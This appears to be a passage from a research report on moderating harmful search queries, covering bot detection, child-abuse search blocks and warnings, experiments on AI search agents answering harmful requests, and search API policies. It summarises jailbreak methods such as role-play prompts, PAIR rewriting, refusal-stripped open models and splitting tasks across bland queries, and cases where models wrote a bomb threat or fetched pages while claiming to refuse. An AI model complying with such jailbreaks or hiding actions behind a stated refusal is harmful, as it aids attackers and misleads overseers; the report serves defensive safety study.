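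Both groups sent queries steadily from data centres and would count as bots. They could be told apart only by the wording of their queries. An AI agent works much like the first group, since a person makes a request and a program in a data centre does the searching. Even here, harmful intent isn't always clear from the wording, because a person could use a background check to find someone they meant to harm.

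Data centres sent only a small part of the bot traffic in 2011. In the May sample, Zhang and colleagues traced about 100 million queries to data centres and 2.3 billion to botnets. The botnets used more than 8 million addresses, but only 6% of those appeared in botnets again in October, so a blocklist would have gone out of date quickly. The share that reappeared was higher for data centres, at 34%, but blocking those addresses could also have blocked the unrelated services that often share them.

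### When harmless programs search the same way

Most of the signs that separated SearchAudit's suspects from ordinary people in 2009 also appear in the agent traffic that Ning and colleagues recorded on DeepResearchGym, the search API for researchers. The traffic isn't labeled for harm, but there is no reason to think most of the agents were attacking anyone.

| Sign | SearchAudit's flagged queries | Ordinary users of Bing | Agents on DeepResearchGym, 2025 |
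|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 98.8% without | 2.7% without | None recorded |
| Clicks on results | Almost none | In over 85% of searches | None recorded |
| Time between queries | About 7 seconds on average | Over 2.5 hours on average | 10 seconds or less for 56% of gaps within a session |
| Results fetched per query | About 15 pages | About 1 page | Usually 1, 5 or 10 documents |

Agents also sent near-duplicate queries in about 32% of the steps from one query to the next, with a median gap of 6 seconds, and such pairs shared about 78% of their results. Ning and colleagues suggest that the agent may be stuck or may be checking its evidence, but someone reading the log without knowing that an agent had sent the queries could easily take them for a script working through variations of a search.

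To find groups, SearchAudit and SBotScope both treated machines with the same software description and similar behaviour as probably part of one operation, so they would treat unrelated customers of a single agent product the same way. SBotMiner's first step fails for a different reason, because it compares clicks and agents don't click.

Following attackers from one query to the next would also be harder. SearchAudit collected all of an address's searches for the day, but a chatbot company can send thousands of people's questions through one account. SearchAudit's proxy rule would probably exclude such an account, along with any attacker using it. The search provider could track individual users if the company passed on an identifier for each of them, though this would reduce their privacy. The Project Honey Pot check has a similar weakness, because the address that sends an agent's search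 may not be the one that later sends the spam.

The number of results an account requests still helps somewhat to distinguish attackers from ordinary agents. SearchAudit's suspects fetched about 15 pages per query, and ordinary agents want far fewer results, so an account that kept asking for every available result would stand out. But the attackers of December 2009 had already avoided requesting so many pages by adding random words to their queries, which gave them new results on the first page.

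The wording of the query is more useful, because a search for every site running a particular version of a forum program is suspicious whether a person, a script or an AI agent sends it. When Zhang and colleagues ran their patterns over queries that Bing had not labelled as automated, they found another 12.4 million suspicious ones, most from addresses the detector had missed. Many of the patterns for finding vulnerable sites had stayed in use for almost three months. But the attackers had little reason to change them, because SBotScope only analysed old logs and blocked no searches.

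Researchers disagreed about how easily attackers could change their wording if a provider started refusing queries. John and colleagues argued that an attacker can't leave out the telltale words, because a query won't bring up the right pages without them. Provos and colleagues had found that very different queries could return nearly the same forums. AI agents probably make rewording easier, because a language model can write a new query each time. DeepResearchGym also matches pages to queries by meaning, so a query there needn't contain the exact words on the page.

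The result filter that Google's researchers preferred in 2006 avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a query's wording or sender.

None of these methods would do much about someone looking for a single page on how to make a poison. One such search would not give SBotScope enough similar queries to find a pattern, and SearchAudit would need a known example to start from.

No search company appears to have published a comparable study of attackers' queries in its logs since 2013. A patent application, *Identifying Malicious Queries*, covers SearchAudit's scoring and feedback loop but doesn't show that Bing ever used them on live searches. Ning and colleagues have released their agent logs with the IP addresses removed. This protects the users but prevents outside researchers from repeating SearchAudit's main step, collecting every query sent from a suspicious address that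 day.

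## Blocking and warning on searches for child abuse material

Since 2013, Google and Microsoft have removed illegal pages from the results of searches for images of child sexual abuse and shown warnings to the people searching. This is the longest-running case of search providers moderating queries for safety. A warning may frighten or persuade these searchers into stopping because most of them are people, whereas it would have had no effect on the worms and bots in the earlier cases.

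### The blocks of 2013

Before 2013, search engines mostly removed abuse images after someone reported them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds illegal images and gets them taken down, gave search engines lists of pages and search terms. According to its *IWF Response to Prime Minister's Statement*, the keyword list held 446 terms in July 2013.

David Cameron, then the British prime minister, thought this was too little, because an image that nobody had reported could still turn up in the results. In his speech of 22 July, *The internet and pornography* (Cameron, 2013), he asked search engines to treat two kinds of search differently. If someone typed "child" and "sex", the engine should offer harmless readings such as sex education. If the terms left no doubt about what the person wanted, it should return no results. The police would draw up the list of unambiguous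 terms, and Cameron threatened legislation if the companies refused to use it.

The government's account of what followed, *PM hosts internet safety summit* (2013), says Google and Microsoft had argued in July that such blocking couldn't be done and shouldn't be. Within days or weeks, Bing was showing British users a pop-up warning when they typed a term from the police list. TechRadar's *Bing UK adds pop-up warning for illegal child abuse searches* pointed out that the pop-up didn't block anything. By 18 November both companies had gone much further:

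- Google changed its ranking so that more than 100,000 search terms no longer led to illegal content, and placed warnings above the results for more than 13,000 queries, as Hui (2013), in *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results*, reported.
- Microsoft made similar changes to Bing. Microsoft (2013) said these also covered Yahoo searches that ran on Bing.
- Both companies stopped their autocomplete features from suggesting terms for abuse material.

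Google removed illegal pages from the results of many more searches than it put warnings on. That makes sense, because the removal does little harm to someone with an innocent reason to search, while a message about a crime may alarm them. Google and Microsoft also handled ambiguous searches differently. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing To Block Child Pornography Terms & More* (2013) reports that a search for "child pornography" returned nothing on Bing. Google returned pages about arrests and about groups that fight such material, so a journalist or a worried parent could still use its results.

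British police tested their list of terms in November and found that the engines no longer returned abuse images or links to them. Critics doubted that this would matter much. Jim Gamble, who had run the police centre responsible for the list, told Hui that offenders "don't go on to Google to search for images" but used peer-to-peer networks, in which users copy files directly from one another's computers. The Conversation's *Blocks just move child porn under the counter* said the filters would stop people from drifting into the material but would not stop a determined person. It also raised the concern that the government would extend the blocking to other subjects, and noted that both companies had already filtered searches to satisfy Chinese censors.

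### A 67% fall in known search terms

In *Web-based child pornography* (2015), computer forensics researcher Chad Steel tested whether the searches had become rarer. He started with common terms from his 2009 study and used statistics tools from Google and the Russian search engine Yandex to find related ones. He kept a term only if at least 75% of its related queries were specifically about abuse material, which left 72 English terms. He then tracked their popularity on Google Trends from January 2011 to August 2014.

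Searches for these terms on Google fell by 67% from July 2013, while searches for adult pornography stayed level. On Yandex, which had introduced no comparable measures, searches for the same terms did not change. The fall on Google was therefore probably not part of a worldwide loss of interest. People also did not move to Yandex in large numbers, whereas the Santy worm's creators had moved to Yahoo in 2004. Some people had already been using Yandex to look for abuse material. Searches there from the United States were 33 times as likely to concern such material as Steel's baseline predicted.

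The fall began in July, but Google didn't introduce its filters and warnings until November, so it is hard to credit the blocks themselves. Bing introduced a pop-up in July, but only in Britain, and the 67% fall was measured in Google's data. In his speech, which made international news, Cameron said that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were already running a campaign to deter these searches. The government later credited a Google campaign with a 20% drop in attempts to find illegal content. Some people may have stopped searching because they thought someone was now watching, before Google removed anything new from their results.

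Searches that use known terms can also fall by more than total searches for the material. Suppose that people make 1,000 searches a day with the listed terms, and that the number drops to 330. If 300 of the missing 670 searches now use unlisted words, total searches have fallen by 37%, not 67%. If another 200 have moved to a peer-to-peer network, the total has fallen by only 17%. Steel's data would look the same in both cases as it would if the total had fallen by 67%.

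The terms people use to search for this material change over time. About 20% of the most popular terms in 2014 differed from those of 2009, and some had lost popularity well before the blocks. Such gradual change wouldn't explain a sudden drop in July 2013, but people may have changed their wording faster once the old terms brought up warnings. Britain's Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) heard that offenders invent terms out of numbers, exclamation marks and words from other languages. According to IICSA's *Preventing access to indecent images of children*, the Internet Watch Foundation's keyword list had grown to just under 500 terms by May 2019, and the foundation had another 8,500 it lacked the resources to assess.

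Steel acknowledged that he couldn't tell people who had given up from people who had moved to peer-to-peer networks or to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The best-supported conclusion is that far fewer people used well-known terms on the largest search engine. That still has some value, since a newcomer is likely to start with those terms.

### Google's new warning, 2025

*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google's own researchers, used better data because it covered whole search sessions, meaning mostly continuous runs of queries that could last from a few minutes to a day. The study was about a change in the wording of Google's warning. Since 2013, the box above the results had mainly told people how to report abuse images. On 12 February 2025, Google replaced it in eleven countries with a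 box that stressed the consequences of looking for such material and, in most of those countries, linked to confidential help.

The main analysis covered nine of these countries. It left out Britain, where the old box already offered help, and South Korea, where Google had found no suitable helpline. The researchers randomly sampled sessions in which Google's classifier had labelled at least one query as seeking abuse material, and checked whether another such query followed. The sample contained 696,653 sessions from the nine countries and 371,673 from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but showed no warning.

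The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in one group over time and subtracts the change in a comparison group, so that anything affecting both groups equally drops out. With invented percentages, the calculation looks like this:

| Sessions with a repeat query | Before 12 February | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that got the new warning | 40% | 38% | −2.0 points |
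| Comparison countries | 45% | 46.8% | +1.8 points |
| Estimated effect of the new warning | | | −3.8 points |

The real estimate was also a reduction of 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.0. When the researchers used only European countries, the estimated reduction was 5.6 points.

This figure measures how much better the new warning worked than the old one. It is easy to misread as the effect of having any warning, because the comparison countries had none. In the invented example, the two groups already differed by five points before the change, and the method doesn't account for that gap. Some of the gap might come from the old warning and some from ordinary differences between countries, but the calculation can't separate them. The effect of having any warning could therefore be much larger than 3.8 points, or it could be small if most of the people whom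 a warning can deter respond only to the new wording.

The method also assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the new warning. Umbach and colleagues had less than four weeks of earlier data to check this. The trends matched in the two analyses above but did not in a third, which compared speakers of different languages within the same countries, so the researchers abandoned that analysis.

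News events in the weeks after the launch distorted the comparison. Danish police arrested a former politician over abuse images, and many Danes apparently searched for the story once and then stopped. Google's classifier counted them as seeking the material, so more people in the comparison countries seemed to have been deterred, which probably hid part of the warning's effect. Google displayed the old warning on about 20 million queries a month, including false positives such as searches by people following a news story. The study gives no estimate of how many were false positives, so the filter's precision is unknown.

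Few people took up the offer of help. People clicked a helpline link in 0.73% of sessions, about 5,000 times in the sample. In Britain, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. All five helplines that shared their own figures recorded an immediate rise in visitors, from about one more a day in Ireland to 58 more in Germany, though the German estimate is uncertain. Google sampled only part of its traffic, so it sent more than 5,000 people to helplines in total, and the data don't include calls made from a separate phone.

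Umbach and colleagues followed people only to the end of a session, so they could not tell from Google's logs whether someone had closed the page out of shame or closed it and opened Tor. They recommend that other companies test their warnings with randomised trials. They also summarise a few small randomised trials run earlier by Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor, and colleagues. Prichard's team set up decoy websites that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography, and found that both threatening and therapeutic warnings dissuaded some men from entering. These trials are more direct evidence that a warning works better than none, although the material was legal.

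### The Pornhub trial

Pornhub, a large pornography site, has its own search engine. The site's owner, Aylo, bans more than 28,000 search terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. From February 2021, British users who searched for one of them saw a warning that the material was illegal. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot, reThink, which gave scripted answers and directed people to the Stop It Now helpline.

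The independent evaluation, *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), counted 4.4 million warnings, half of them from before the chatbot's launch. The total is uncertain because the site's analytics recorded 2.2 million displays for the chatbot period, while the chatbot's operator recorded 2.8 million.

The best-known result is that almost 82% of the 2.18 million sessions with at least one warning contained only one, so the user triggered no further warning in that session. Scanlan and colleagues called these the "desist" group, but the figure is weak evidence that the warning made anyone stop. The site identified sessions by a browser cookie, so a person who opened a private window or switched to another device started a new one. Someone who reworded the search with a term that wasn't on the list would also count as having stopped. And nobody knows how many people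 would have made only one such search without a warning, because the researchers received no data from before February 2021.

A comparison over time is more informative. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, about 101 of every 100,000 searches used a banned term. A year later, with the chatbot running, the rate was 80. In July 2023, Aylo switched the chatbot off for four weeks, and the rate was 88. The fall and partial rise are what we would expect if the chatbot helped, but the measurements were a year apart and Aylo had changed the warning's text twice in the spring of 2023, so other explanations remain possible. According to the evaluation, the project's impact also faded, most markedly after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

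The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 clicks to the helpline's website and 68 known calls or chats. According to notes from those conversations, several callers were in a panic and thought they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others wanted help to change. A third group treated the helpline as technical support and became angry when its staff couldn't remove the warning. One user told the chatbot they had searched for "child" by accident and asked how to get off the page.

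### How well removal worked

Search providers can remove results regardless of how the searcher feels, mainly by hash matching, which IICSA's *Detection of images* describes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA program turns an image into a string of numbers, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have already judged illegal. It still recognises an image that someone has cropped or recoloured. The Internet Watch Foundation's list held more than 420,000 hashes by December 2019. The foundation also keeps a list of web pages that contain such images and updates it twice a day.

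The technique works only if companies apply it thoroughly. In 2019 the New York Times wrote a program to look for abuse material on search engines. Global Citizen reports that the program found images on Microsoft's Bing that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's own tool, recognised. It also found known images through Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. In November 2019, British police said that known images were still within "three clicks" of mainstream search engines, according to IICSA's *Future proposals*. These reports also count against Gamble's view that offenders don't use search engines. The Irish Times' *Child abuse* describes a man arrested with more than 400 images who said he had found some of them through Bing.

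Some alarming results were legal. After an earlier press report about Bing, Microsoft examined the images and concluded that they showed adults, but it still changed Bing so that searches related to child abuse would no longer return adult pornography. IICSA's *Media reporting* concluded that bad publicity seemed to drive such improvements as much as the companies' own commitment did. Outsiders may therefore need to keep testing providers that filter voluntarily.

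### What carries over to agents

The evidence on warnings comes from people, and little of it applies to AI agents. An agent has no job or family to lose and no shame about calling a helpline. If a search API sends it a warning, the model may stop because its developer trained it to, or it may carry on with the task. We can't infer how often it would do either from the 3.8 points in Google's study. The study's measure would also be hard to use for agents, since they often send near-duplicate queries for harmless reasons, as Ning and colleagues found on DeepResearchGym.

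A warning could still deter the person who gave the agent its task, but only if the agent's operator showed it to them and they believed that someone could trace the search to them. A search provider usually can't trace the search to a person. American law requires online companies to report abuse material they find to a national clearing house, with details that may identify a suspect, such as an email or IP address. Usually only the agent's operator has such details about its user, so it is much better placed to give a warning or make a report.

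Removing an illegal image from a search index works almost the same way for AI agents as for people, because the image is missing from everyone's results, including those of scripts and the customers of any company that resells the results. Removal doesn't stop an agent that already has the page's address, but some internet providers also block access to known pages. BT, a large British provider, checks its customers' traffic against the Internet Watch Foundation's list of pages, and in 2015 it stopped an average of 36,738 attempts a day to retrieve abuse images. This kind of block may not cover an agent running in a data centre, because the agent doesn't use a household's internet connection.

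Other harmful searches lack two features that made these measures possible. The first is broad agreement about the material. Peter Barron, Google's communications director, defended the 2013 changes by calling such images "a case apart", illegal everywhere in the world. He overstated this slightly, because according to Steel, Russia then banned making and distributing the images but not possessing them. Still, hardly anyone argued that the pages should stay in the index, and an analyst could judge an image once and add it to a list that every provider could use.

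Second, few people type an offender's code word by chance, so blocking searches for it rarely affects other users. But criminals searching for software flaws or dangerous biology mostly use the same words as everyone else, so the police would struggle to write a list of terms that caught only them.

Nearly all of these queries would fall into Cameron's ambiguous group, for which Google chose to filter the results instead of refusing the search. To do the same for a toxin, a search provider would have to decide which pages nobody should find, and many of the useful pages would be in medical textbooks.

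## Experiments on AI agents that search

Whether a search provider should filter an AI agent's queries about toxins depends partly on whether the agent is more dangerous with search than without it. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving the same harmful requests to models with and without search. Small models usually became more harmful when they could search. Blocking their queries or removing pages undid only part of the increase, and retraining the model usually worked better.

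### Harmful answers with and without search

Zhan and colleagues turned four open models into search agents. The models were small by 2025 standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each agent could search up to three times and got three documents per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The researchers used 1,732 harmful requests from three collections. Most requests in the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and StrongREJECT ask directly for something harmful, while those in WildTeaming use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's refusals. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

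| Harmful answers, without search → with search | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 29.8% → 39.8% | 31.3% → 52.7% | 87.0% → 87.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 16.2% → 29.1% | 14.3% → 27.3% | 81.7% → 83.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 10.5% → 11.8% | 8.8% → 7.9% | 68.5% → 69.1% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion | 5.9% → 12.7% | 1.9% → 11.2% | 56.3% → 54.9% |

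On direct harmful requests, search nearly doubled the 7B model's harmful answers but made almost no difference to the 14B model's. Search also made little difference on WildTeaming, where the jailbreak prompts got most of the models to comply most of the time even without search. When the researchers trained the 7B agent only to answer general-knowledge questions correctly, it searched more and its harmful rate on StrongREJECT rose again, to 36.3%.

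On outright harmful requests, harmful answers were rarest when an agent didn't search. Harmful answers also tended to follow unsafe search queries, but the queries may not have caused them, since a blatantly harmful request makes both more likely. An agent may therefore still give a harmful answer after a search provider blocks the query.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, had already found a similar effect with live web search. They tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using either Wikipedia or DuckDuckGo. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without search and 85% to 89% with it. Telling the agent to consider ethics before each query usually restored some refusals. But with Wikipedia search, the same instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusals on that set from 85% to 76%.

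### Retraining the agent or filtering its searches

Zhan and colleagues then retrained the 3B and 7B models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. They mixed about 79,000 general-knowledge questions, which they scored for correct answers, with about 12,000 harmful requests. For a properly formatted response to a harmful request, the reward was:

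R = 0.5 × [A + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

Here A is the score for the final answer. It is −1.5 if the answer is harmful, and otherwise 1 to 4 depending on how much safe help the answer gives. Each v is the score for one query: +1 if the query is safe, −3.5 if it is unsafe, and 0 if the agent didn't send one.

Suppose an agent sends a safe query and then an unsafe one, and gives a safe answer rated 3. Its reward is 0.5 × [3 + 0.01 × (1 − 3.15)], or about 1.49. With two safe queries, it would have been 1.51. The query scores hardly change the total, but training applies each score at the query that received it, so the model can learn which queries raised or lowered its reward.

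Zhan and colleagues reported in their October 2025 preprint that this training cut the 7B agent's harmful answers by over 90%, compared with the agent trained only for usefulness. Their published version, from March 2026, reports higher rates of harmful answers for the retrained agent and a cut of over 70%. Averaged over the three collections, the published figures work out to a cut of about 84% for the 7B agent and 62% for the 3B agent.

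| 7B agent, published version | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for usefulness | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Same agent, unsafe queries blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% |
| Same agent, unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% |
| Retrained with the answer score only | 10.2% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Retrained with answer and query scores | 6.7% | 3.3% | 15.6% |

Blocking queries and removing documents, the two things a search provider could do, barely helped. Retraining worked far better, and the answer score alone accounted for more than 80% of the improvement on each collection.

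The retrained agents lost little usefulness on general-knowledge tests. The 7B agent matched the agent trained only for usefulness on one test and did slightly better on two others, while the 3B agent lost at most 1.3 percentage points. But these tests don't measure whether the retrained agent would turn away a nurse who asks about an overdose. On StrongREJECT, the retrained 7B agent ran searches on only 4.9% of requests, down from 68.6%, so some of its safety came from not searching.

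A result filter could probably do more on the open web than it did in this experiment. The experiment used an encyclopedia, which contains few working instructions for crimes, so the filter had little to remove.

It is fairer to judge a search filter by how much of the increase from search it removes, since it shouldn't be expected to stop answers that the model would give without searching. This can be calculated from the results in *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used a much larger model to judge each query or document.

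| Harmful answers | No search | Search, no filter | Query filter | Result filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RRB | 24.7% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, StrongREJECT | 25.9% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 30.3% |
| Llama, RRB | 10.2% | 16.4% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| Llama, StrongREJECT | 4.8% | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7.0% |

By this measure, the query filter removed between 21% and 66% of the increase, and the result filter removed between 15% and 59%. On WildTeaming, the query filter brought both models' harmful rates below what they were without search. Withholding search results alone can't explain that, so the blocked query may also have made the models more cautious.

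Retraining didn't always beat filtering. On Llama, Zhan and colleagues' method left an average harmful rate of 24.8%, compared with 20.5% for the query filter. Shen and colleagues' own method trains the agent to choose a safer action at the step where it first goes wrong. It had the lowest average harmful rate on both models, 18.0% on Qwen and 14.6% on Llama.

Both teams added the filters only to agents without this safety training, so we don't know how much a search provider's filter would add to the safety of a well-trained agent.

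### When warning pages make answers worse

Filtering search results relies on the assumption that the remaining pages are harmless. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested that assumption with a framework called AgentREVEAL. They first built HarmURLBench, a collection of 1,405 real web pages paired with 320 harmful requests. For each request, they looked for up to five pages, ranging from one that opposed the harm to one that supplied the harmful material.

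They found the pages with a program that combines results from Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. For 296 of the 320 requests, the program found a page that a language model judged to supply the requested material directly. A quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, but the program also found such a page for at least 216 of the other 240, so a filter on search results would have many pages to remove.

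In the main experiment, eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters received a harmful request along with the address of one of the pages, which they could fetch. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposed the harm | 2.25 |
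| A relevant, neutral page | 2.71 |
| A relevant page that supplied the harmful material | 2.91 |

Pages that opposed the harm raised the average score by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25. The score also measures how far each answer goes, so this increase doesn't mean that 25% more answers were harmful. The average rose for seven of the eight models, but the increase was statistically reliable for only five.

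In one case, the researchers asked a Qwen model to write a convincing bomb threat. The model refused when it had no web page to read. After reading a fire-safety page on how to evacuate a building and record the details of a threat, it wrote the threat in full and added a note that sending one is illegal.

The page contained no threat to copy. In similar cases with two Qwen models, 88% to 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. The researchers also replaced the words about the harmful topic with neutral ones and kept the warnings. The 14B model's estimated chance of starting its answer with a refusal was 92% with no page, 30% with the original page and 81% with the altered one. Reading about the topic seems to weaken the refusal, and the model then writes the harmful text mostly from what it already knows.

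If a search provider removed every page that supplied harmful material, and agents read pages opposing the harm instead, the score would fall from 2.91 to 2.25 on these averages, undoing about 60% of the increase over having no page. To undo the rest, the provider would also have to hide the fire-safety page, which people responsible for a building need.

A real filter would also miss many harmful pages. When Nawal and colleagues ran the collected pages through Llama Guard, Meta's open model for detecting unsafe text, it flagged 39% of the pages that supplied harmful material and 19% of those that opposed it.

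The main limitation is that the researchers gave the models a web address instead of having them search. A search returns several pages at once, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a mixture of good and bad pages.

### Larger and newer models

Warning pages had much less effect on some commercial models. Nawal and colleagues repeated the test on six of them, leaving out copyright requests. The score rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two of Google's Gemini Flash models. All six models are now old, but the differences between them suggest that a developer's safety training can remove most of the problem.

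A newer model's refusals can still depend on the software around it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, in several agent programs built for scientific work. DrugAgent raised compliance with direct harmful requests by 70 percentage points, to 72%, while STELLA left all four models about as safe as before.

The researchers also used PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside an agent program. For GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. The test didn't isolate the effect of search, so we can't attribute the increases to it.

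### Should the developer or the search provider act?

A developer that runs the model itself can usually judge a harmful request much better than a search provider can. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 577 pairs of harmful requests and relevant pages. It flagged 97% of the pairs when it read only the request, and 46% when it read only the page. They then replaced each request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page. Llama Guard never flagged the instruction alone, but it flagged 35% of the pairs when it read the instruction and page together.

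A search provider will often be closer to the neutral case, because an agent's query can be almost as bland as that instruction. An agent can also split a harmful task across several queries, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

The developer can also check the finished answer, which a search provider never sees, before the user receives it. In the same study, Llama Guard cut the share of harmful answers from 46% to 5%. But its false positive rate was 21% to 25%, so a company that used it this way would annoy many harmless users.

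Safety training needs to cover what an agent searches for as well as what it writes. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, examined when models fetch a page for a harmful request. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched a page for 21% to 44% of such requests. Among seven open models, about a third of these fetches came with a written refusal in the same turn. In those cases, a developer who read only the reply would think the model had declined, and a search provider that saw only the query would not know about the refusal.

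The researchers then trained the seven open models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples. In three models, fetches for harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, and the models still fetched pages for at least 95% of harmless requests. In the other four, the training also disrupted harmless use of the tool. This kind of training can make agents search more safely, but developers need to check that it hasn't impaired other behavior.

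None of this helps if someone privately runs an open-weight model to do harm. That person may not need to remove the safety training themselves, because modified versions are publicly available. Yu and colleagues used versions of four open models that other people had modified to try to stop them refusing. The ordinary Qwen model refused 96% of one set of harmful requests, while the modified version refused 6%. The modifications worked less well on the other three models, which still refused 47% to 79%.

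A search provider could add most here, since it may be the only company that could notice the agent's activity before any harm occurs. When a developer runs its own model, the provider would mostly be giving a second opinion based on less information.

The experiments provide little evidence of how well a filter would work against such an operator, because nobody in the filter tests tried to get round the filter by rewording queries or switching to another provider.

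An attacker could also avoid search providers. Zhan and colleagues' agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia, so no provider saw their queries. In the follow-up study, Nawal and colleagues gave seven open models a tool for opening web addresses but no addresses to open. Six of the models made up addresses and tried to open them for 16% to 58% of harmful requests, although invented addresses often don't lead to a real page.

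### Dangerous knowledge already in the model

People often object to search filters on the grounds that models already contain much of the information the filters would hide. The experiments give this objection some support. In the follow-up study, Mistral 7B rarely fetched a page for a harmful request, but it still gave harmful answers in 64.5% of the cases where it didn't fetch one. In the fire-safety example, the model also wrote the threat without finding one to copy.

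But these studies measured whether an answer broke a safety policy, not whether its instructions would work. The judge may score a confident poison recipe as fully harmful even if every important step is wrong. Search results may matter most when they correct such mistakes. Search did improve accuracy on harmless questions. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, Zhan and colleagues' 7B model answered 19.7% of the questions correctly without search and 28.1% with it.

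Nawal and colleagues tried to measure more directly what the models knew. They removed two Qwen models' tendency to refuse, then asked them for harmful material without giving them a page to read. The 7B model gave substantially harmful answers to 45 of 100 requests and the 14B model to 27, which suggests that small models lack much of the material. But the larger model probably knows at least as much as the smaller one, so some of its failures may have been remaining refusals.

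The reply should become stronger as open-weight models improve. If a model can answer more chemistry questions without searching, a search provider would have less influence over the private operators whom a developer can't watch. The reply is much weaker for facts that change or that few people have written about. A model can't reliably learn from training which websites are still running a vulnerable forum program this week, or where a particular person now lives. An agent that needs those facts has to look them up, and a search provider is often the easiest source.

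## What search APIs filter and forbid today

Companies that sell search to AI agents already remove some results and forbid many harmful uses. But their filters were mostly built to block pornography, and their rules against hacking or weapons research work only if someone notices a violation. None of the settings described below withholds search results because a query looks dangerous.

### Adult-content settings

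Brave's *Service APIs* describes a content filter with three levels. "Off" filters nothing, "moderate" (the default) removes explicit content, and "strict" also removes suggestive content. An older Bing API had a similar filter. Its default level removed adult images and videos but left pages with adult text, according to Microsoft's *Web Search API v7 query parameters*. Microsoft's manual for the newer service, Grounding with Bing Search, lists no such setting.

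Google's Agent Search, which developers use to build search into their own software, has a setting called SafeSearch that removes pornography, violence and gore from website results. Customers turn it on or off with each request, and Google warns that it isn't completely accurate. Two research projects with nearly the same name are unrelated to this setting. Zhan and colleagues' *SafeSearch* retrains agents to search safely, while *SAFESEARCH*, by Dong and colleagues, tests how agents cope with unreliable pages.

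Exa has a broader option called moderation. Novita AI, which resells Exa's search, describes it as a filter for "unsafe content" in the results. It is off by default, and the description doesn't define "unsafe."

All of these are result filters that the customer controls. They suit a company that doesn't want its chatbot to quote pornography, but an operator who wants harmful material can turn them off. Most would also let through a page about making poison, because the page isn't sexually explicit or gory.

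According to Brave's help page, its public search engine never returns content flagged as unlawful, even to people who have switched Safe Search off. API customers search the same index, so the filter probably covers them too.

Google's other filter applies to the summaries that Agent Search can write from the results. It checks them for derogatory, sexually explicit, toxic or violent text even when SafeSearch is off. The customer's request can also trigger this filter, and the API then returns a code for a possible policy violation instead of a summary. This is the closest of all these controls to a query filter, but Google describes it as withholding only the summary, which an agent usually doesn't need because its own model reads the pages.

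### Forbidden uses

Providers cover hacking and weapons in their contracts instead. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026) bans using the API in connection with hacking, surveillance, hazardous material, multi-level marketing or any illegal activity. Tavily's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans uses that help with malware, phishing, credential theft or "weapons-related wrongdoing". You.com's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "researching the application, development, or construction of hazardous materials, weapons, or other harmful instruments".

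You.com's rule on weapons depends on the topic of a search, while Tavily's depends on the customer's purpose. Read literally, You.com's rule would stop a historian from using an agent to find out how engineers built the first atomic bombs. Tavily's would allow it, since the historian is doing nothing wrong. A provider can often recognise a query's topic but rarely its purpose, so You.com's rule is easier to enforce, but it would also affect many more innocent customers.

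Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) has less on dangerous knowledge. It forbids attempts to break into servers reached through the service, stalking, the exploitation of minors and anything else illegal, but doesn't mention weapons or malware by name. Customers who get the service through an enterprise product such as Azure Foundry have a separate contract. Google also divides its rules among several documents. Its *Custom Search JSON API Additional Terms of Service* requires customers of that API to accept two other sets of terms.

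Brave leaves most of the detection to its customers. A company that builds a chatbot on Brave's API must hold its users to similar rules, monitor them for violations and promptly suspend anyone who breaks them. That may suit a chatbot company, but it offers little protection against a customer who intends harm, because that customer would be responsible for policing itself.

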